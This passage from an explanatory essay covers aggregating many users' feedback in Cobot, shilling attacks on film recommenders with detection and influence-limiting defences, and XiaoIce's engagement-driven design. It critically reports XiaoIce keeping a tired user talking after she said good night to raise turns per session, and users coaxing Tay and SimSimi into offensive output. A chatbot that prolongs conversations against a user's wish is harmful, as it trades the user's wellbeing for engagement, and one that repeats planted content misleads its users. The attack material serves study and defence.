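One alternative is to maximise the benefit of whoever is worst off. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats this as one of several possible welfare functions, which are rules for combining different parties' benefits into a single number. In the corridor, maximising the worst-off party's benefit would make the agent use both doors. But it requires comparing Ann's benefit with Ben's, which Shelton was trying to avoid. If Ann doubled her rewards, she would seem to benefit twice as much from each trip, so the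 agent would give her only a third of the trips to equalise the benefits.

### When one person has more at stake

Equal votes also don't reflect how strongly people feel. Someone who finds a roll call mildly amusing gets as much say as someone who finds it unbearable. The college-admissions chatbot had the same problem.

Ecoffet and Lehman studied the problem with moral theories in place of users. In one of their simulations, a runaway trolley is about to hit several people, and the agent can divert it so that it hits one bystander instead. Utilitarianism favours diverting it, but a theory that forbids actively causing harm does not. The researchers first gave each theory a voting budget proportional to the agent's credence in it. The theory with more credence then won regardless of how many people were in danger, because both theories always used their whole budget.

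An alternative called variance voting divides each theory's preferences by their typical spread before adding them up. With this method, the agent became more willing to divert the trolley as the number of people in danger rose. But the result could also depend on options that both theories rejected. When the researchers added a disastrous option of this kind, the agent stopped diverting the trolley in many cases. The new option increased the spread of utilitarian preferences more than the spread of the other theory's preferences, so utilitarianism had less influence on the choice between the original options.

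A program can calculate which options are better under a moral theory, but it has to rely on people to report their own preferences, which they may not do honestly.

### Dishonest rewards and extra accounts

Shelton writes that setting the votes at equilibrium ensures that no one could do better by "lying" about their rewards. This is true only if everyone else's votes stay the same, but when someone gives dishonest rewards, the program changes its estimate of what they want and then recalculates the other users' votes too.

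Suppose Ann wants 60% roll calls and 40% introductions, while Ben wants 60% sports quotes and 40% introductions. If both give honest rewards, the equilibrium is 37.5% roll calls, 25% introductions and 37.5% sports quotes. Now suppose Ann rewards only roll calls, so the program estimates her preference as 100% roll calls. Her whole vote then goes to roll calls, and only Ben's vote goes towards introductions. The policy becomes 50% roll calls, 20% introductions and 30% sports quotes. Ann benefits from lying, because the policy's divergence from her true preferences falls from 0.47 to 0.39. Its divergence from Ben's rises from 0.47 to 0.69.

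This incentive is hard to remove completely. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if honesty is everyone's best choice whatever the others report. They prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten people. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

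Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by making stronger assumptions. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent can adjust those features independently. The agent can then estimate everyone's weights and use the median weight for each feature. A person whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates are uncertain, but it shrinks as the agent collects more data.

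Equal votes and medians don't prevent one person from gaining influence by using several accounts. Suppose Ann, who always wants action A, brings a second account into the room with the nine users who want an even mix. Two of the eleven votes are now for A, so its probability rises from 0.11 to at least 2/11, or 0.18, even if the other nine users give it nothing. In LambdaMOO, she would have had to train Cobot from both accounts and keep both in the room, where many of the regulars knew one another, whereas false profiles on a film site don't face that scrutiny.

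### What Cobot used

The Cobot papers leave it unclear how much of this method the deployed version used. Isbell and colleagues do not report whether Cobot set the votes at equilibrium when it mixed the policies, or whether it counted people who had never given feedback. They also describe the design as combining value functions (estimates of future reward), and adding those up would bring back the problem of people using different scales.

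Cobot's learning algorithm, at least, differed from the one in Shelton's paper, which describes fitting an ideal policy to past returns. Cobot used a policy-gradient algorithm, which directly adjusts the weights of a policy to increase expected reward.

User M, whose policy put nearly all its probability on one kind of roll call, would have had considerably less influence if Cobot used equilibrium votes rather than plain averaging. In a room with four other residents whose policies were even, that roll call would have had a probability of about 0.29 under plain averaging and 0.20 at equilibrium. With nine such residents, the probability would have been 0.20 under averaging and 0.11 at equilibrium, the same as if M had been absent.

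Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards M's preferences when M was present. This fits plain averaging better, but not conclusively, because the researchers do not report how many people were usually in the room with M. If Cobot did use plain averaging, it only partly stopped heavy trainers from dominating. M would have had one vote like everyone else, but because most other votes were nearly even, M's could still decide which action was most likely.

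## Film recommenders and false rating profiles

Cobot acted in front of the whole Living Room, so it could not please two residents who wanted different things at the same moment. A film site can avoid much of this conflict between honest users by showing each user a different list. But each list may then depend on the ratings of only a few people, and false profiles can take the place of those people.

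Collaborative filtering predicts how much a person will like something from the ratings of people with similar tastes. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) applied it to Usenet, a network of more than 8,000 discussion groups where readers had trouble finding the few articles worth their time. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5 under a pseudonym, and the system predicted their scores for articles they had not read. The GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota later built MovieLens, a website that does the same for films.

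### From similar ratings to a prediction

GroupLens calculated a correlation between each pair of readers from the articles both had rated. The correlation is +1 if their ratings rise and fall together, -1 if they move in exactly opposite directions, and 0 if there is no relation. To predict a reader's score for a new article, GroupLens weighted other readers' ratings by these correlations. In an example from the paper, Ken has a correlation of +1 with Meg and a negative one with Lee. Meg likes a new article and Lee doesn't, and both ratings raise Ken's predicted score. Nan has partly agreed with Lee in the past, so Lee's low rating pulls her predicted score down to 3.75, below Ken's.

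Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, give the formula in a form that MovieLens used for several years:

p(u,i) = m(u) + Σ_v w(u,v) × (r(v,i) − m(v)) / Σ_v |w(u,v)|

Here p(u,i) is the predicted rating of film i for user u, m(u) is the user's average rating, and r(v,i) is the rating that another user v gave the film. The weight w(u,v) is the similarity between the two users. The sums run over the user's neighbours, the most similar people who have rated the film. MovieLens ignored people with opposite tastes, so someone like Lee would have had no effect on Ken's predicted ratings. Subtracting m(v) corrects for generous and strict raters, as Breese and colleagues describe.

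Factions cause little trouble for this method. If half of all users love horror films and hate musicals, and the other half do the reverse, site-wide averages are as useless as they were for terse and long replies. But once a user has rated a few films, the method finds neighbours in the user's own half, and its predictions follow that half's taste. Resnick and colleagues worried that readers might split into isolated "tribes", but hoped that most people would belong to several groups, since two people can agree about technical articles and disagree about jokes.

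They also thought that readers had a reason to be honest, because dishonest ratings would spoil the predictions they received. This is true of people who want recommendations, but someone who creates a false profile to promote a film doesn't need them.

### How a few profiles change a score

Suppose the system predicts a user's rating of a film by averaging the ratings of the user's five nearest neighbours. If all five gave the film a 2, the prediction is 2. If three false profiles that rate it 5 replace three of these neighbours, the prediction rises to (2 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 3.8, which makes a film the user would probably dislike look worth watching.

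The same three ratings would barely change a site-wide average. If 1,000 people had given the film a 2, three 5s would raise the average only to 2.01. A personalised prediction uses ratings from a handful of users instead of thousands, so the attacker only has to get false profiles into that handful.

Lam and Riedl tested how well false profiles could manipulate recommendations, a tactic they called shilling, after the shill who poses as an independent customer. They used MovieLens data with 7,463 users, 3,404 films and almost exactly a million ratings. They picked 22 target films, including one that nobody had rated and one with 2,654 ratings, and added 25, 50 or 100 false profiles. Each profile gave the targets the highest score to promote them, or the lowest to bury them, and gave ordinary-looking scores to every other film. In a crude version of the attack, those ordinary-looking scores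 varied around the average for the whole site, while in an informed version they varied around each film's average, which MovieLens displayed publicly.

The researchers attacked two algorithms. The user-based one was the formula above with 20 neighbours. The item-based one compares films instead of people. It finds the films whose ratings most resemble those of the target and averages the user's own ratings of them. Two algorithms, two versions of the attack, two aims and three sizes made 24 experiments. When the aim was promotion, the predicted ratings of the target films rose by these amounts on the five-point scale:

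| False profiles | User-based, crude | User-based, informed | Item-based, crude | Item-based, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

With the user-based algorithm, one informed false profile for every 300 real users was enough to raise the predictions by a full point. Adding more false profiles had much less effect. A filter that caught 75 out of 100 false profiles would have left about four fifths of the shift in place.

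The effect on what people saw was even larger. Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations included an average of 0.57 target films. After 100 informed profiles were added, the average was about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list. Under the item-based algorithm, the most successful promotion raised the average from 0.24 to about 0.8.

The item-based algorithm was harder to manipulate, probably because a false profile's rating of the target film never enters the average. Someone who gave a 2 to every film that resembles the target will get a prediction of 2, no matter how many false profiles give the target a 5. The profiles can only change which films count as similar, and attackers can't easily control that effect. One crude attack meant to lower the targets' rankings made them appear in users' top 40 more than three times as often, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

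These attacks were unrealistically strong in one respect, because each false profile rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated about 134. The largest attack therefore supplied a quarter of all the ratings while adding only 1.3% to the number of accounts. Lam and Riedl noted that an operator could easily have caught such accounts by their number of ratings, and expected real attackers to be subtler.

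An operator who monitored only the overall accuracy of the predictions might not have noticed the false profiles. The average error never rose by more than 0.023 points, because the targeted films made up less than 1% of the total. Under the user-based algorithm, films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the top 40. This is a problem for a film site, since a new release has few ratings and its makers have the most to gain from promoting it. Lam and Riedl suggest starting new films off with ratings from critics or trusted volunteers. Earlier research on MovieLens had found that people tend to shift their ratings towards the prediction they see, so false ratings may also skew honest ones.

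### Manipulation of commercial sites

One longtime MovieLens user was convinced that new films were being shilled. Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of shilling and found none. Commercial sites offer better evidence of it, though often with few details.

The best-known case involved Amazon. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which summarises a CNET story from December 2002, Amazon's page for a spiritual guide by the televangelist Pat Robertson listed a sex manual for men as an item that the guide's shoppers had also shopped for. Amazon generated the list automatically from what customers had viewed and bought. The company investigated, and a spokeswoman said that the link did not come from hundreds of customers visiting both items while shopping. Amazon removed it. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) treats the incident as manipulation,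 though perhaps not for profit. Amazon's statement supports this but does not identify who was responsible or how they did it.

The case is also a reason for caution about item-based methods. Amazon's list linked products to other products, much like the more resistant of Lam and Riedl's algorithms. But it was based partly on browsing data, which anyone could influence for free by viewing two products' pages.

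In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami mention a side market where people could pay for votes on Digg, a news site that let users vote on articles. In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues found that outsiders could manipulate the personalisation on YouTube, Amazon and Google to make content of their choice more visible.

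Some of the evidence has become less accurate as later papers repeated it. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) lists Amazon, Sony and eBay as companies that have reported suffering from shilling. In the Sony incident that Lam and Riedl describe, however, Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 that it had itself used quotes from invented critics to advertise its films.

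### Spotting false profiles

The most direct defence is to find the false profiles and remove their ratings or give them less weight. An account that has rated every film on the site is easy to find, but one that behaves like an ordinary user is much harder to detect. Lam and Riedl's informed profiles were more conventional than those of many real users because their scores stayed close to everyone else's except on the target films. A filter that flags unusual ratings could easily miss them.

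When false profiles are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest users than false profiles. In Lam and Riedl's largest attack, a detector that catches 95% of false profiles and wrongly flags 5% of real users would have caught 95 of the 100 false profiles, but it would also have flagged about 373 real users. About four out of five flagged accounts would have belonged to real users.

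Recent detectors filter at the user level, using large language models to judge a user's whole history. *SemanticShield* (2025) trained such a detector on false profiles from six known attack methods and an equal number of genuine users. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called LoRec that uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud, then gives suspicious users less weight when it trains the recommender. Lower weight seems better than removal when the detector is unsure, because a wrongly suspected user still has some influence on the recommender.

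Attackers can adapt to such detectors. Qiao, Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, used a generative model to produce false users. On three datasets and five recommenders, the false users promoted their targets more strongly than earlier attacks and were harder to detect. Jia, Liu and colleagues, in *PORE* (2023), call this a cat-and-mouse game and propose to end it with mathematical guarantees that do not depend on recognising the attack.

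Yan and Van Roy had already proved one such guarantee for a class of algorithms that they call linear. These treat the data as a mixture of two populations, one honest and one false, without knowing which is which. As a user rates more films, it becomes clearer which population the user resembles, and the false data loses influence. Nearest-neighbour methods don't reliably correct themselves in this way, because false profiles can stay among the neighbours while honest ones drop out. For linear algorithms, Yan and Van Roy show that

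distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1 / (1 − r))

where r is the share of the data that comes from manipulators and n is the number of films the user has rated. Distortion is the average KL divergence, the measure from the previous section, between the predictions with and without the false data. If 10% of ratings are false, a system that would otherwise predict likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time can stay at 75% by asking new users to rate 21 films first. By the same calculation, it would need about 139 films if half the ratings were false. In tests on Netflix ratings, a nearest-neighbour algorithm suffered far more distortion than the bound allows, while a linear algorithm and a closely related one stayed below it.

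However, the guarantee covers the average over all the films a user rates. Yan and Van Roy say that it doesn't protect any particular film. Someone can promote a single film without moving the average much, as Lam and Riedl's attacks did.

### The influence limiter

Resnick, who had helped to design GroupLens, worked with Sami on the influence limiter, a defence that checks whether an account's earlier ratings improved the predictions, not whether its owner is lying.

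The limiter keeps a separate balance for each account with each person who receives recommendations. When the account rates a film, the limiter records how much this changes the person's predicted rating. If the person later rates the film, the limiter checks whether the change brought the prediction closer to the actual rating, and adds the improvement to the account's balance or subtracts the harm. The next time the account rates something, the limiter shrinks its effect so that the worst possible harm cannot exceed the balance plus a small starting allowance. The allowance is c/n, where n is the number of false accounts the site's operators want to withstand and c is the most total damage they will accept from those accounts.

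In a simplified example of how an account gains influence, 0 means that Ann dislikes a film, 1 means that she likes it, and error is the squared difference between the prediction and her rating. The site wants to limit the total damage from 100 false accounts to 1, the largest possible error on a single film, so each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. Before Ben rates a film, Ann's prediction is 0.5. Without a limit, his rating would raise it to 0.9, but his first rating can move it only to 0.51. If Ann does like the film, Ben's allowance grows. His second rating can then move a prediction by about 0.02, and his third by almost 0.04. After seven correct ratings, his eighth has its full effect.

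A dishonest account can also build up a balance by rating honestly and then use it to submit a false rating. But the harm it does can never exceed the good it has already done by more than 0.01, so 100 such accounts can do at most 1 unit of net damage in total. This limit holds however few honest raters there are, which is a considerable advantage over methods that assume an honest majority.

The drawback is that the limiter discards most of what Ben contributes while his balance is small. For the same protection against 10,000 false accounts, the starting allowance would be 0.0001, and he would need 14 correct ratings instead of seven. The wait only doubles for a hundred times as many attackers because the balance nearly doubles with each correct rating. In general, the information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c.

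Resnick and Sami proved that any method with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, also discard an amount that grows with the logarithm of n/c. This is because false accounts can build a good record by luck. If 1,024 of them guess at random whether Ann will like each film, about one will be right ten times in a row, so a site that expects more false accounts has to demand a longer record before trusting anyone. If there were no limit on the number of false accounts, the site would have to ignore everybody.

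A site therefore still needs a way to limit the number of accounts. Yan and Van Roy consider asking for a credit card, but on a site that sells nothing, this would invade people's privacy and drive them away. Counting only purchases would make lying expensive, but it would discard page views, which contain much more information.

The logarithmic loss is more serious than it sounds because it falls mostly on people who rate very little, as most of the voters in Kostakos's data did. The influence limiter would give these people almost no influence, while the prolific users who already dominate the ratings would soon earn full influence.

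The guarantee is also limited to a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, and doesn't cover how that rating may distort later predictions as more ratings arrive. The limiter gets no feedback if Ann never watches the film, so an account that wrongly lowers a prediction may escape the penalty by putting her off the film, while one that wrongly raises it is likely to be caught. Resnick and colleagues noticed this asymmetry in 1994, and Resnick and Sami list correcting for it as an open problem.

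Honest factions fare better because the balances are separate for each recipient. A horror fan whose ratings don't help lovers of musicals can still earn influence with other horror fans. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* applies this idea to communities whose members must decide whom to deal with. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups' tastes are incompatible.

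### Recommenders that read text

Recommenders still commonly compare users by what they like. *The Like Trap* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents that rely on these recommendations, cites Pinterest and Twitter among the companies that have documented such methods. Shilling usually aims to promote an item to everyone, but Lam and Riedl had already suspected that attacks on specific users would be more effective and harder to detect.

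Language models have also made it possible to manipulate recommenders without false ratings. If a recommender reads product descriptions, a seller can sway it by changing the wording, and the *Trustworthy Recommendation* survey considers systems built on language models especially vulnerable. *GuardAgent* (2026) points out that earlier detectors mainly looked for strange strings of characters, and that fluent promotional writing had received little attention. It proposes a detector that keeps revising its own rules as attacks change. The influence limiter would help little here, because it restrains accounts that rate items, and a seller can rewrite a description without rating anything.

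To measure the harm, researchers need to know how much of a promoted item's exposure comes from the attack. *CoSimRec* (2026) runs each simulation with and without the attack, using the same users, items and recommender, and subtracts the item's exposure in the run without the attack from its exposure in the run with it. It then divides the difference by the number of interactions the coordinated accounts used, so that a large, ineffective campaign doesn't look more efficient than a small, effective one.

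Not every coordinated campaign is hostile. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) was inspired by readers on TikTok who organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors because they believed recommenders were suppressing these books. The researchers simulated a similar campaign with data from the book site Goodreads, and recommendations improved significantly for the readers with niche tastes whom it was meant to help. A detector that looks for coordination might well flag the participants as shills. Under the influence limiter, they would gain influence over readers who liked the recommended books and lose it over readers who did not.

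## XiaoIce and learning from hundreds of millions of conversations

After each reply from a chatbot, the user either writes back or stops. This gives the chatbot a signal from everyone who talks to it, whereas a film site depends on visitors choosing to rate films. Microsoft designed its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce to keep people writing back. The name means "Little Ice", and news reports often spell it XiaoBing.

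Microsoft launched XiaoIce on the messaging app WeChat on 29 May 2014, and within 72 hours users had added it to 1.5 million group chats. According to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (2014), the first version drew on 15 million real online conversations. Tencent, WeChat's owner, removed the chatbot six days after launch. About a month later it reappeared on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, where it gained more than 400,000 followers.

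*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of how the chatbot worked. Zhou, Li and colleagues designed XiaoIce at Microsoft, and most of the figures on its success also come from them.

### How XiaoIce worked

XiaoIce's dialogue manager kept track of the conversation and decided which component should respond. Core Chat handled open-ended talk, and about 230 skills did more specific jobs, such as reporting the weather, telling a story or comforting someone who was upset. An empathy module labelled each message with the user's apparent mood, intent and opinion, and specified what the reply should be like. It also filled in missing context, so "I don't like him" became "I don't like Ashin" if the conversation was about the singer of that name.

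Replies also had to fit XiaoIce's persona, which came partly from users. The designers collected millions of people's conversations and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether their messages contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young and female, so on WeChat XiaoIce became an affectionate, reliable 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour. This was user-level filtering, since people who behaved badly had no influence on the character. The reasoning is a little odd, though, because well-behaved people don't necessarily want to talk to someone like themselves.

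In its formal description, XiaoIce was a reinforcement learning agent. Its state was the conversation so far, including the empathy module's labels, and its reward came from the user's responses. A top-level policy chose between Core Chat and the skills, and the chosen component used its own policy to pick a reply. In one conversation, a user was nervous about a singing competition at work. XiaoIce chatted about it, moved on to music and brought up the singer Ashin. The user called this boring and mentioned going to bed, so XiaoIce changed the subject to one of Ashin's songs and offered to play it.

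In practice, XiaoIce's learning was much less automatic than Cobot's. Its top-level policy was a set of triggers, some produced by machine learning and others based on keywords. Staff wrote the policies for most of the skills by hand. Zhou and colleagues leave training the whole system with reinforcement learning to future work. In the system they describe, the development team mainly did the learning from rewards, by testing changes on users and keeping the ones that worked.

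### Turns per session

The team measured success mainly by conversation-turns per session (CPS). In the paper's examples, a turn is one user message and XiaoIce's reply.

If the reward is 1 for every turn, the total reward for a session is its number of turns. Suppose a user is equally likely to leave after any turn. An average of 5 turns then means a 1 in 5 chance of leaving after each one, and an average of 23 means 1 in 23, or about 4%. At that rate almost every reply gets an answer, so a single answer reveals very little. A single departure isn't much more informative, because the user may have been bored or may just have reached their bus stop.

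The signal is useful only when collected from many sessions. Under the same assumption, reliably detecting a gain of half a turn on an average of 23 requires about 32,000 sessions with the change and another 32,000 without it. Cobot received feedback from 254 people in five months, so it could not have run such a test.

XiaoIce's team ran these comparisons, known as A/B tests, all the time. A component that determined when to change the subject raised Core Chat's CPS by 0.5 over a month. The component detected signs of boredom, such as replies of "OK" or "I see". Comments on users' photos doubled the CPS of conversations with images. The empathy module made no significant difference to CPS, but during its test on Weibo the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The team released the module. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many users XiaoIce gained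 without it, so other causes may explain some of the growth.

The designers wanted to reward long-term engagement, so they averaged CPS over one to six months. A chatbot can prolong a session by asking "what do you mean?" again and again, but few people will come back. A quick weather report shortens the session but gives the user a reason to return.

A longer measuring period doesn't fully solve this problem, because people who give up on the chatbot drop out of the average. If half the users have sessions of 10 turns and the other half 30, and all of them chat equally often, the average is 20. If the first half leave for good, the average rises to 30. The team therefore needed its second measure, the number of active users, to notice this loss.

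| Generation | Launch | Average CPS | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

The biggest jump in CPS came with the third generation, which added images and voice and brought XiaoIce to Japan. So many things changed at once that it is hard to say how much of the increase came from learning from users.

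Zhou and colleagues compare XiaoIce's average of 23 turns with 14.6 for the latest systems in Amazon's Alexa competition and 9 for conversations between people in their own user study. They also give a range of 1 to 3 for ordinary digital assistants, but that comparison is not very informative because a good assistant finishes the job quickly.

The figure of 660 million needs more caution because the paper calls these people "active users" but defines them as subscribed users, on more than 40 platforms in five countries. Someone who subscribed and never wrote again would presumably still count. By May 2018, Microsoft had collected more than 30 billion exchanges between XiaoIce and its users. That is about 45 per subscriber over four years, or two average sessions. Unless Microsoft left out a large share of the exchanges, many subscribers must have hardly used XiaoIce.

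### How users' talk became XiaoIce's talk

Those 30 billion exchanges were also XiaoIce's main source of replies. Core Chat used a database of messages paired with replies. The first pairs came from social networks, forums and comments on news sites, and after the launch Microsoft added XiaoIce's own conversations. By the time of the paper, 70% of its replies came from those conversations.

Each pair had to pass a filter before entering the database. The empathy module labelled the message and the reply, and the filter kept only pairs whose reply was empathetic and fitted XiaoIce's persona. It also removed personal information, garbled text, spelling mistakes and inappropriate content. The persona therefore affected both how XiaoIce behaved and what it could learn. Users who preferred a blunt or sarcastic companion would have had trouble teaching XiaoIce to be one, even if there were millions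 of them.

When a new message arrived, Core Chat searched the database for similar messages and retrieved up to 400 of the replies to them. A neural network trained on the same database wrote up to 20 more replies. Up to 400 more came from a second database of sentences from lectures and news articles.

A ranking model then scored each candidate on how well it fitted the latest message, the conversation as a whole, and the persona and mood that the empathy module had specified. For candidates from the database of pairs, the score also depended on how closely the original message matched the new one. XiaoIce picked at random from the candidates that scored above a threshold. If there were none, it used a line that staff had written in advance, such as a suggestion to talk about something else.

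The ranking model learned from about 50,000 conversations labelled by people, who were partly predicting whether the user would keep talking. They gave a reply 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it was likely to keep it going, and 2 if it was likely to delight the user and drive the conversation forward. For a user who had just failed an exam, advice to try again next time earned a 1, and a joke that at least the user could stop wondering about the result earned a 2.

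The team trained the photo-commenting system on 28 million images with six comments each. It assigned the labels 1 and 2 automatically, without human judges, based on how often users had followed up on a comment. This is the clearest case in which continuing to chat counted directly as a vote.

It is less clear whose words XiaoIce was repeating. A conversation pairs the user's messages with XiaoIce's replies and XiaoIce's messages with the user's replies, and the paper does not specify whether the database contained both kinds of pairs. If it contained only the first kind, XiaoIce was mostly recycling its own earlier replies, and users influenced it mainly through what they asked. If it also contained the second kind, XiaoIce could repeat anything a user wrote to it to other users, provided the message passed the filter.

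The second design would be much easier for trolls to exploit. SimSimi, an older Korean chatbot that Microsoft used as a benchmark for the first XiaoIce, let users teach it replies directly. Thailand banned the app in 2012 after people taught it to swear and to criticise politicians. Anyone trying to plant a reply in XiaoIce would at least have had to get it past the filter and the ranking model.

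### One user or everyone

XiaoIce also adapted to individual users in ways that did not change what other people saw. Within a session, it kept the conversation in a working memory that started empty each time. Between sessions, it kept a profile of the user's age, gender, interests, occupation and personality. One user told XiaoIce his secrets, and it called him by a nickname it had given him.

All users shared the same reply database, ranking model and neural network. Staff could delete a bad reply from the database, but not from a network that had already trained on it.

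Some components of XiaoIce used data from both the individual user and other users. Its choice of a new topic, for example, depended on both the user's own interests and how often other users had accepted that topic. This resolved some disagreements, since football fans and manga readers could each get their own subject. But each platform had a single persona for everybody, so users who disliked it could only leave.

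### What a long conversation means

If continuing to chat counts as positive feedback, the people who chat the most give the most of it. XiaoIce's longest written conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, as many turns as 311 average sessions. Zhou and colleagues checked that the user was a person and not another chatbot. Someone who tried XiaoIce once and disliked it added one short session to the average session length and didn't affect it again.

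Suppose one person has ten sessions of 50 turns each, while nine others have one session of 5 turns each. The average over all sessions is about 29 turns, although nine out of ten people stopped after 5. Averaging each person's sessions first, then averaging across people, would give 9.5. The paper does not make clear which method the team used.

CPS also counts hostile turns the same as friendly ones. According to Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016), a journalist from the newspaper *Southern Weekly* interviewed XiaoIce on Weibo in the summer of 2014 and asked why it didn't get angry when so many people insulted it. A troll who trades insults with a chatbot for 30 turns adds more to the average than a satisfied user who stops after 20. A thumbs-up at least expresses approval, although training on it can also cause problems, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT in 2025.

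The hardest distinction is between enjoyment and dependence, because both would produce long conversations. Many people valued XiaoIce. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that users felt emotionally supported and had a more positive outlook after talking to it. Spencer (2018), in *Much more than a chatbot*, a feature published by Microsoft, describes fans who sent love letters and gifts, and a group who invited XiaoIce to dinner and ordered an extra meal in case it came. XiaoIce used one comforting skill, triggered when users sounded extremely unhappy, in more than 50 million sessions. Some of these people may have found real help, and others may have been talking to XiaoIce instead of to anyone else.

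One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a long conversation is good for the user. A woman waiting for a late train writes that she is exhausted and says good night. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. She says good night again a few turns later, and it jokes that it is nearly time to say good morning. They go on to discuss loneliness and love for more than 20 further turns. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success in which XiaoIce helped her regain her confidence after a break-up. That may be true, but she was also tired and tried to leave, and the chatbot kept her talking. Every additional turn would raise CPS in either case.

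The designers worried that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality could give people unrealistic expectations and that some might become addicted. They set a 30-minute timeout to force people to take short breaks, and thought XiaoIce could suggest going to bed to anyone who started a long conversation at two in the morning. These limits are sensible, but they don't change the objective, which rewards longer conversations whether the user is happy or unable to stop.

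A better test might be to ask a random sample of users, a week after a long conversation, whether they were glad to have spent the time. The team asked for explicit feedback when it tested new features, but the paper does not report that feedback.

### Removal from QQ

Around the beginning of August 2017, Tencent took XiaoIce and a chatbot called BabyQ off QQ, another of its messaging apps. According to ABC's *Rogue chatbots taken offline in China* (2017), QQ had introduced both in March, and Tencent removed them after users shared conversations in which the chatbots seemed to criticise the Communist Party.

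Microsoft developed XiaoIce, which the reports call XiaoBing. BabyQ came from the Beijing company Turing Robot. Liu writes in *'My China Dream is moving to the United States'* that Turing Robot developed BabyQ jointly with Tencent, but Tencent described both bots as the work of independent companies.

The evidence for what BabyQ and XiaoBing said is mostly screenshots. In Reuters' *Chinese chatbots re-educated to answer sensitive questions about the country* (2017), BabyQ answers "no" when someone asks whether it loves the Communist Party, and XiaoBing says its dream is to go to America. Reuters could not verify another image, in which BabyQ appeared to call the political system corrupt and useless.

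Tencent said only that the bots were offline for "adjustments". BabyQ suggested changing the topic when Reuters tried it on Turing Robot's website. A version of XiaoBing still available on WeChat replied to political questions that it was too young to understand. These answers resemble the lines that XiaoIce's staff wrote for improper messages, though the WeChat version may already have been answering this way before the removal.

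The reports contain no sign of an organised attack like the one on Tay, Microsoft's attempt to repeat XiaoIce's success in English. They also do not establish where the answers came from. Given XiaoIce's design, one possibility is that it reused harmless answers in a different context. Someone asked about their dreams on an ordinary forum might have said they wanted to go to America, and that exchange would have passed the filter easily. But the same answer would have become a political statement if XiaoIce retrieved it for a question about the "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that even a simple "yes" can cause offence in the wrong context.

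Tencent's decision determined whether XiaoIce could reach QQ's users at all, whereas the designers' filters determined which exchanges could affect the chatbot. Users' preferences had little to do with Tencent's decision. A cheeky answer that people share with their friends may well lengthen conversations, so the same reply could succeed by the designers' measure and get the chatbot banned. Liu found it unclear whether Tencent had acted on a government order or censored the bots on its own initiative. Either way, the makers of any chatbot on the platform now had a strong reason to avoid political subjects, whatever their users wanted to discuss.

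### XiaoIce by 2026

Microsoft turned the XiaoIce team into a separate company in 2020, with Li Di, one of the paper's authors, as chief executive. In January 2024, Li admitted in TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di* that chatbots were no longer what interested users most.

Li left later that year after a struggle for control of the company. He told the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *独家对话“小冰之父”* (2026) that the largest shareholder had prevented his team from training large language models in China in 2023, while competitors were racing to build them. By 2026 the company had shut down its main app, X Eva, and most of the founding team had left. Li started a new company, Nextie, with former colleagues, and its first product entered testing on 17 September 2026.

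Li has also changed how he measures success. He told 凤凰网 that counting daily users is worthless for products built on large models because it leaves out the cost of computing. He would rather compare that cost with revenue. By this measure, a user who chats for 29 hours only adds to costs unless the conversation brings in revenue.

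## Tay and the coordinated attack of March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 to test whether a chatbot like XiaoIce would be as popular in the United States. Tay imitated the slang of a young American woman, was aimed at people aged 18 to 24, and chatted on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft took it offline within a day, after it had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted women who were already targets of online harassment.

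There is good evidence that Twitter users got Tay to post racist messages. There is much less evidence that Tay learned anything from them, though the incident is usually described as users teaching it to be racist.

### Sixteen hours online

According to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, Tay sent its first tweet at 8:14 am. Around 2 pm Eastern time, someone posted about it on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan with a long history of offensive pranks. The thread received 315 replies, and users filled it with screenshots of what they had got Tay to write.

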